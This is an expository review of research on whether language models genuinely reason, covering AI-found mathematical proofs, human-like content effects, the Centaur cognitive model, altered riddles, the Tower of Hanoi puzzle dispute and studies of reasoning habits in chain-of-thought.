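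The mathematician Timothy Gowers considered this explanation for the unit distance result. He first thought the model had proved Erdős right, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". He added that he was not claiming this had happened. He proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guessed that this one would need fairly short hints. But he saw no obvious sign in the model's chain of thought that it explored ideas less efficiently than people do.

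Arul Shankar, another commentator, read the same chain of thought. The model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. If the text is a fair record of the process, the model did generate and test candidates, but it had to judge for itself which idea was promising. Mathematicians work in much the same way. Tsimerman thinks AI has an advantage partly because it can work on difficult problems for longer without getting overwhelmed.

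Selection also took place outside the model, since OpenAI tried it on a whole collection of problems. Wood warns that the published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. This is a good reason not to infer that the model is reliable, but it doesn't change how the model found this proof.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports running many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem, without internet access. The software passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next, over 15 rounds. The agents independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. So one model's long chain of thought and an organised search by many agents may be partly interchangeable.

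Of the three cases, the Aaronson-Ambainis proof probably fits the critics' reply best. The run took days, used several instances of a model and addressed a problem where Lean can check a formal proof automatically. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it. But the result was a proof of a conjecture rather than a counterexample, so Gowers's picture of a lucky find is less convincing here.

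The spanning tree algorithm fits less well. A simple automatic test could not have picked out the right candidate, because running an algorithm on examples cannot establish that it is fast on every possible network. Three people can study only a few long arguments closely, so the model must have done most of the selection itself, though the authors' statement about where the ideas came from doesn't show how many it discarded first.

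A larger set of results also counts against search by outside software as a general explanation. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The company said most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). An agent can still try and reject a great many ideas in one run.

It is less clear whether the reasoning resembles a person's. Shankar called the unit distance argument a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she described the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Both proofs are evidence of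 mathematical ability, but the second gives little reason to think the model was simulating a human mathematician.

After learning to imitate text, OpenAI's May model and GPT-6.2 Astra were trained further as reasoning models, and PSI built a research system around the model it used. The results therefore don't show what a base model could do with a well-chosen prompt. Supporters of the imitation view can say that the later training improved an ability that prediction had already produced, while critics can say that rewards for correct answers created it. Proofs from the finished systems are not evidence for one account over the other, because such systems would be expected to succeed under both.

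## The view that people match patterns too

Researchers who think models only copy the surface of reasoning and those who think models have a working capability usually agree that pattern matching differs from reasoning. Some cognitive scientists reject this contrast because human reasoning also depends heavily on content. A person may solve a problem about beer but fail a logically equivalent one about letters and numbers. Few people would conclude from this that humans can't reason, so a similar failure shouldn't settle whether models can. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make the related argument in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that critics who call models "just" next-token predictors often don't specify which capacity the models lack.

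### How content affects human reasoning

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose only the cards needed to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose the D, but far more of them add the 3 than the 7, although no letter on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got it right less than half the time, according to Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

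In another version of the task, the cards stand for people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The logical structure is the same, but many more people correctly choose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. A familiar setting doesn't always help, though. Several studies found that people did poorly with other plausible rules.

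Whether people believe a conclusion also affects how they judge the argument for it, which psychologists call belief bias. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read are professors. Most people see that it doesn't follow that some students are professors. If we replace "professors" with "people who write essays", the argument has the same flaw, but people often accept it because the conclusion is believable. In an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

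### The same effects in models

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models share these weaknesses. They wrote new problems, so that no model could have memorised them, and gave them to people and to five models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On arguments like the one about professors, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. On an easier task, such as deciding what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models did well, and content made no detectable difference to accuracy. In both tasks, models tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer.

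The models resembled people less on Wason's puzzle. People did no better than chance overall, though the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only when the rule was realistic. The larger models generally did better than people and made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentioned, while models were more likely than people to choose a card like the F, to which the rule doesn't apply. When a strong model wrote out its reasoning first, it was fairly accurate even with arbitrary and nonsense rules.

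Content effects are only one of many human biases. The review by Tang and Kejriwal lists at least thirteen biases and mental shortcuts that models had shown by 2024, and seven that they had not. A model that resembles people in how it judges arguments may therefore differ from them in other ways.

### Soup on the table, stove on

Logic puzzles are unusual tasks, and people may handle everyday situations better. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this with 433 short items about cause and effect and about where things are. Each item had a missing word or phrase and two possible answers. They collected answers from 142 people in January 2025 and compared them with answers from 46 models.

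In one item, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The participant has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer". Both answered correctly when the soup was on the stove. People were also highly accurate when the item said that the soup got colder and asked where it was. They evidently knew that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, but often didn't use this knowledge when predicting what would happen.

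Mean human accuracy was 0.71, and guessing would give 0.5. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later asked each person again the questions they had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time raised the odds of a wrong answer the second time nearly fourfold, and some people wrote justifications for their mistakes.

The model that matched people best was gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google. The table compares its preferences with human accuracy for eight of the eleven item categories. The model's preference is its raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one, so a negative number means that the wrong answer scored higher on average.

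| Kind of item | Human accuracy | Model's preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| In front, behind, left or right of a distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front, behind, left or right of a nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
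| North, south, east or west of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| North, south, east or west of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

Each category came in two forms, one asking for the outcome and the other for the cause or starting situation. Across the resulting 22 groups of items, the correlation between human accuracy and the model's preference was 0.89. For example, both people and the model did worse on whether a painting north of Ali is still north after Ali turns around than on the same question about Chicago. The match is striking, but it is between averages, which smooth out differences on individual items.

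To isolate the effect of content, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 96 more items, in sets that differed only in the object. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew in the same place. The correlation between people and gemma-4-12b on these items was a more moderate 0.40.

When over 99% of people give the same "wrong" answer, they may have understood the question differently from the people who wrote it. A reader told that there is stew and that Ali turns on the stove can reasonably assume that Ali is going to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan would count this as pattern matching, because the word "stew" brings an unstated situation to mind. But someone who reasons by picturing the kitchen and working out what would happen would also picture a pot of stew differently from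 a cup of coffee. So the difference between the stew and coffee cases can't by itself show which process people use.

### Switching off parts of the network

Researchers can break a model's reasoning into its parts, which they can't do with a participant's. Studdiford and Lupyan examined the model's attention heads (which they sometimes call "neurons"), the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They looked for which heads responded to a problem's structure and which to its content.

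They changed each problem in two ways. Replacing "the painting is north of Ali" with "the mountain is north of Ali" changes the content but not the answer, while replacing "north" with "south" changes the answer. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran the model on the changed problem, copied the activity of a single head into a run on the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. The model contained both content-sensitive heads, which mattered more when the painting became a mountain, and structure-sensitive heads, which mattered more when north became south.

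Next they switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Switching off a few of the most content-sensitive heads made gemma-4-12b's answers noticeably less like people's. Switching off the same number of structure-sensitive heads had a smaller effect, smaller even than switching off heads at random. The pattern also appeared in the combined results for 15 models and in the items that differed only in the object.

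Studdiford and Lupyan switched heads off and showed that the model's likeness to people depends on the heads that respond to content. The correlation of 0.89 could not establish this, because a model might reason from the structure of each problem and still happen to find the same kinds of problem difficult as people do, and a head might contain information about content that the rest of the network ignores.

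Two things weaken this conclusion. First, some of the lost likeness to people may result from general damage to the model. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off disturbs everything the network computes afterwards, and it also reduced accuracy more than switching off the others did. The comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out, because those heads could come from any layer. Second, the subtitle refers to "shared mechanisms" in people and models, but the intervention reveals a mechanism only in models, while the evidence about people is still their answers.

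Studdiford and Lupyan are more cautious in their discussion. They accept that language models may also have abstract models of the world, and that people can step back and notice their mistakes. They think people and language models both rely on pattern matching for everyday problems because it suits those problems. Events in a kitchen, for example, depend on many particulars, so ignoring them is rarely useful.

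### What shared errors can establish

The larger models' preferences still helped to predict human accuracy after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how ordinary each item's wording was. Without this control, the match might only show that people and models both do better on ordinary wording. Their measures of ordinariness were how common each of the item's three-word sequences is and how improbable its text was according to GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

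But both measures capture how ordinary the whole item is, not which answer its words are associated with. People often write about stew warming on a stove, so a model could learn to associate "stew" and "stove" with "warmer" even when several words separate them. The controls therefore rule out crude word counts but not richer statistical associations. On Studdiford and Lupyan's view, this may not matter, since people might rely on similar associations.

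Models might also make human errors because they learned from human text, which Lampinen and colleagues say could happen in two ways. Models may copy faulty inferences that people have written down, or people and models may each develop the same habit because it usually works, since most situations people meet and most sentences models read are believable. A supporter of the surface view would give the first explanation, so human-like errors alone aren't enough to show whether that view or this one is right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest training models on deliberately altered text to see which features produce the errors.

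The errors of more capable models also matched people's less closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 on the everyday items and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, well above the human 0.71. R1 still resembled people somewhat, since it tended to write longer reasoning for the items that people found hard. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that further training taught these models to form abstractions better suited to the task, but say they can't draw strong conclusions without examining the models' internals. If capability means succeeding even when the content changes, R1 was probably more capable than the participants on these items.

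More accurate models may not generally resemble people less. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 published experiments, mostly on commonsense reasoning. Larger models tended to match people better, but even the best were a long way from reproducing human judgement. In text-only experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when one half of the participants' answers were used to predict the other half's.

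Wu and colleagues also considered whether the models failed to match people because they performed better. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and on those Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and people scored 0.79. Gemini matched people best in the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. This is compatible with the result for R1 and GPT-5.2, which clearly outperformed people. Models may become more like people as they approach human accuracy and less like them once they exceed it, though neither study tested this directly.

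### Models trained on human choices

In the experiments on content effects, models resembled people without any training on the participants' answers. In other tasks, researchers have had to train models on people's answers to produce the resemblance. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) tested whether Meta's LLaMA could predict how people choose between gambles. Without further training, its predictions were close to chance. They then fitted a single extra layer to predict people's choices from the network's internal activity. With this layer, LLaMA predicted new choices better than a specialised psychological model did. Its internal activity therefore contained enough information to predict what people would choose, even though LLaMA didn't choose as they did. Binz and Schulz said they had so far learned no more than this about human cognition.

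A much larger project followed in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), where Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a later Llama model on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose choices it had not seen. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the option a person actually chose (an average loss of 0.44), compared with about 57% for specialised psychological models (0.56) and 56% for Llama without the extra training (0.58). It also predicted people's choices in a version of a familiar experiment that replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

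Critics reply that predicting choices doesn't reveal the process behind them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give an example. Suppose one of two options pays off more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A person who notices will switch. A program that always predicts that the person will repeat their previous choice will be right on nearly every round, but it will never switch if it has to play the game itself.

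Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in such a game well, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training behaved more as expected. In this game, the models were compared with a simple formula for learning from rewards, not with real participants. But Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour when Centaur played three other games by itself. The two teams disagree about one game that both tested.

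Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always choose the option labelled J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models did. In two of the experiments, it did so even when given only the list of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. The results with only the list of choices support this conclusion, although Centaur's predictions got worse in every condition. The order to choose J is a less convincing test, because the record plainly showed that the person was not always choosing J, so a good predictor should have ignored the order.

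A deeper objection is that Centaur could learn to fit almost any regular behaviour. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that a real theory of the mind rules out some possibilities, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur does not rule out such possibilities, because training could make it predict them just as readily. It may therefore describe people's behaviour very well without explaining it.

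Lupyan made a similar criticism of Centaur a year before his own study appeared, when he told The New York Times (2025) that the goal of cognitive science is understanding, not prediction. Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, but hoped it would help researchers develop one. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tried this by having AI agents develop theories of decision-making from choices that Centaur had generated, then testing the theories on ten experiments with real people. According to its subtitle, such theories "can generalize to humans". Any explanation of human choices would then come from the theories, which people can read and test, and Centaur would have supplied easily generated data.

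## Does reasoning survive when a familiar problem is changed?

Several experiments have tested the surface view's prediction that accuracy will fall sharply when a problem's content changes but its structure doesn't. A drop alone doesn't settle the question, because the new version may be harder. For example, most people can recite the months easily in calendar order, but they slow down and make mistakes in alphabetical order, even though they know the alphabet. The better experiments therefore test people on the same problems and check that the model has understood the new content. If a model's wrong answer would have been right for the familiar version, the model probably ignored the change.

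### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

An early dispute of this kind was about analogies between strings of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, people usually answer that i j k l should change to i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 many such problems, along with verbal analogies and grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most of the tasks.

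Critics suspected that the training text contained similar puzzles, which psychologists have used for decades. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet, either by moving between 2 and 20 of its letters or by replacing the letters with symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. Suppose the new alphabet begins h q b t m e k w a r. If h q b t changes to h q b m, then e k w a should change to e k w r, because r comes after a. Someone who answered e k w b would be using the ordinary alphabet.

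On simple problems, people stayed accurate with the new alphabets, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. On more complicated problems, people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter came before or after another in each new alphabet. GPT-4 was almost always right, so it could read the new order but often failed to use it in an analogy. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes, so some of their failures on the analogies may have come from misreading the alphabet.

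Webb and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this criticism, and a similar one by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They pointed out that they had written many of the original problems from scratch. In one, p q r changes to p q s, and the task is to change "cold cool warm" in the same way (to "cold cool hot"). They had also invented the digit grids, on which GPT-3 did better than people. They argued that the scrambled alphabets partly tested whether a model could count along an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run a program to do the counting.

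Both sides may be right about GPT-4. It could apparently work out the rule behind an analogy, but unlike people, it couldn't reliably apply the rule to an unfamiliar sequence unless it had a program to keep track of positions. All of these models came out before reasoning models, so the dispute is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Scrambling the alphabet makes a problem harder as well as less familiar. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Riddle Riddle* by making familiar problems easier. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick, and the correct answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

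The researchers made 30 such pairs. They asked each of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every question ten times, and gave 100 people six questions each. They accepted any answer that made logical sense, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models and people had nearly the same overall accuracy, so comparing only that figure would have hidden the difference between them. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model supplied a trick the question didn't need.

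Fascendini and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. A model that had memorised a riddle was more likely to get it right, but less likely to get the altered version right. This is hard to explain unless the models were sometimes retrieving the old answer. Their high score on genuine riddles therefore isn't evidence of ingenuity, especially since the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle.

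Some of the altered riddles are odd enough that a reader might reasonably suspect a hidden trick. One describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board, and asks how that is possible. People who saw the same wording invented a trick for only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

A more serious limitation is that the models answered with extended reasoning switched off and gave only a one-sentence explanation, while people had unlimited time. The experiment therefore shows what models do when they answer quickly. Even then, the models differed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all the questions correctly and took most of the altered riddles literally, so training on human text doesn't make the mistake inevitable.

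### Puzzles of adjustable size

A puzzle can also be made larger without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models this way on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which received wide press coverage.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
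| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 when n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks in stacks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and between DeepSeek's R1 and the ordinary model V3. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

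On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. Beyond a certain size, about eight or nine discs for the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached this size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

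Shojaee and colleagues then added to the prompt a procedure for solving the puzzle, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This was surprising, because following a procedure should be easier than discovering one. The researchers concluded that the models lacked reasoning skills that generalise.

They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It typically made its first River Crossing mistake by about the fourth move. They suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles might be rare on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, as the surface view predicts. But moves are also harder to choose in River Crossing, which requires checking who is left with whom on both banks and in the boat, while the Tower of Hanoi solution follows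 a simple repeating pattern.

### The arithmetic of the replies

Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus had written. Lawsen argued that the experiment had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Ten discs require 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number. A move takes about ten tokens to write, and the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they had room for the solution with 12 discs but not with 13.

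The output limit explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped results for more than 12 discs. It doesn't explain failures with eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models cut their answers short because they misjudged how much they could write. One had stopped partway through "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the models typically made an illegal move after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, so they had already gone wrong before stopping.

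A simpler explanation is that small mistakes add up. The table shows the chance of getting every move right if mistakes are independent and the model is 99.3% or 99.9% accurate on each move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | All correct at 99.3% per move | All correct at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 80% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 41% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 17% | 77% |
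| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at nine discs. A model that got 99.3% of moves right would do about the same, so a sudden collapse doesn't show that the model has stopped reasoning at that size.

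The Apple researchers checked whether random sampling caused the collapse, and found that R1 did no better when it always chose the most probable token. This rules out sampling as the source of the slips, but a network can also make mistakes without randomness. Even so, a constant slip rate can't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve, which suggests that it became less accurate on each move as the puzzle grew.

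The critic Gary Marcus thought the Apple paper was damaging to language models, but he acknowledged in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He argued that people invented computers precisely to do such long and tedious tasks. This is a fair complaint about the models' usefulness, but it isn't evidence that they reasoned less well than people.

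Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, at most five pairs can all get across, but the Apple researchers had used six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for not finding a solution. They withdrew these cases, but pointed out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for precise figures. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training text. They likened his test to an integration exam in which a student asks to use software. The objection is reasonable, because a model could recall the program without understanding it. But Lawsen's result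 still makes it unlikely that the models failed at eight discs because they didn't know the method.

### What later models and reruns did

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth without progress.

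In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a model made one move at a time in a simulated puzzle that displayed the position after every move. This didn't delay the collapse either. So neither the length of the answer nor remembering where the discs are can be the only difficulty.

Gemini did far better on River Crossing once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This requires nearly 200 crossings, but they are repetitive because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few routes are safe. Gemini could therefore be accurate over a long series of easy steps and still fail on a shorter puzzle that required more search.

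*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The software requested one move at a time, collected several answers and accepted one only when it had a clear lead over the others. Voting greatly reduces errors if they are independent. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, at least two out of three will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The model evidently could make each move correctly, but the software divided up the task and provided most of the reliability.

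Voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checker Jumping, even with the best strategy in the prompt. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few, which mostly differed from model to model. These errors usually involved a long row of identical letters representing checkers of one colour. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave out a letter when copying the row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The models had usually chosen the right move but written down the resulting position incorrectly.

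Pushkin and Abbé reduced these errors by having the model write out eight moves at a time and comparing overlapping predictions. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. In Apple's study, the models' accuracy had collapsed by about four of each colour, or 24 moves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pushkin and Abbé supplied a strategy and outside software, but it does show that some failures came from how the position was written, which has little to do with the puzzle's logic.

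Newer models also made fewer mistakes without outside software. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a test in which models looked up a series of numbers and added them in a single response. Each model was scored on the longest series it got right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, this would mean one mistake in about 540 steps for Gemini and one in about 9,800 for GPT-5.

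Utsho, Ameen and colleagues still found abrupt declines in accuracy in a larger study from spring 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, such as sudoku, graph colouring and the Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than half once puzzles passed a certain size, and getting better at one kind of puzzle didn't make a model better at the others.

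They took the abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that a genuine reasoner would decline gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies a sharp drop even if accuracy on each move stays constant. The lack of transfer between puzzles is better evidence for their conclusion, since a general ability to follow rules should help with all the puzzles.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that Apple's results were due to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but gave no new results on the puzzles. In the same article, Kambhampati said the Apple researchers had found how many steps the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that newer models had raised this limit without necessarily learning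 the underlying procedure. Both accounts fit the improvement so far. Testing models on puzzles much larger than any in their training would help distinguish the two, because a model that had learned the procedure should make only occasional mistakes, while one that hadn't should soon stop following the pattern.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

The Tower of Hanoi tests both reasoning and accuracy over a long task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, instead tested consistency on short, easy questions. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 questions and three variants of each, changing details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. Of the resulting 544 questions, 58% include an image.

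They kept an original question only if at least three out of four people solved it and at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once. This selection favours people, so the test can't show how models and people compare on easy questions in general. But most of the 18 models in the results came out after they had finished writing the questions, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

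Those five scored lower under a stricter rule, which gave credit only if a model answered all four versions correctly on four tries each. They averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

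When one of the 12 best models made any mistake on a set of four versions, it usually had trouble with only one of them. This looks like sensitivity to surface details, since the model could do the same task in the other three. But different models often failed on the same version. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and rarely made mistakes on the others. Some versions were therefore probably harder for models than they looked to the people who had checked them, much as a scrambled alphabet can be harder than an ordinary one.

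The wrong answers suggest a different weakness from the one in the riddle experiment. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. The model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise in only 8%. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the errors, though a second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. Under the strict rule, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only questions and between 64% and 89% on questions with images. The overall score therefore understates how consistently current models reason about text.

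People got 90.8% of the original questions right, usually in about a minute. They answered each question once and didn't see the variants, so the study has no human score under the strict rule. People and models also did badly on different kinds of question. In the larger set from which these questions were chosen, people did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, and did well on counting objects, which models often got wrong.

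When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. The altered riddles were text questions, and the models answered them with extended reasoning switched off, so they might have made fewer mistakes if they had reasoned for longer.

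## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Gemini 4 Carbon did much worse on mathematical and symbolic questions when it reasoned less, so the written reasoning evidently helped, but this result doesn't show how. The model may have used each step to work out the next, as a reader would assume. Or it may have gained mainly from the extra computation, or settled on an answer early and then written a justification for it.

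### Four habits on a number puzzle

In the number game Countdown, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player who must use 25, 30, 3 and 4 once each to reach 32 can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used this game in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* to study four problem-solving habits found in both skilled people and successful models.

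| Habit | What a solver might write |
|---|---|
| Backtracking | "25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out the 30. I'll try multiplying instead." |
| Working backwards from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |
| Setting subgoals | "First I'll get a small number from 30 and 25, then I'll adjust it with the 3." |
| Checking | "30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. That uses every number." |

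A model could learn to write sentences like these even if they don't improve its answers. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect this is true of the "hmm" and "aha" in reasoning models' output.

### Teaching the habits to a weaker model

Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both scored similarly low on Countdown at first. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and to get more of them right. As it improved, it also checked and backtracked more. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before the training, Qwen had already shown all four habits more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely backtracked.

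To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama briefly on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. After this "priming" and the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning led Llama to check and backtrack more often, but to set subgoals and work backwards less often.

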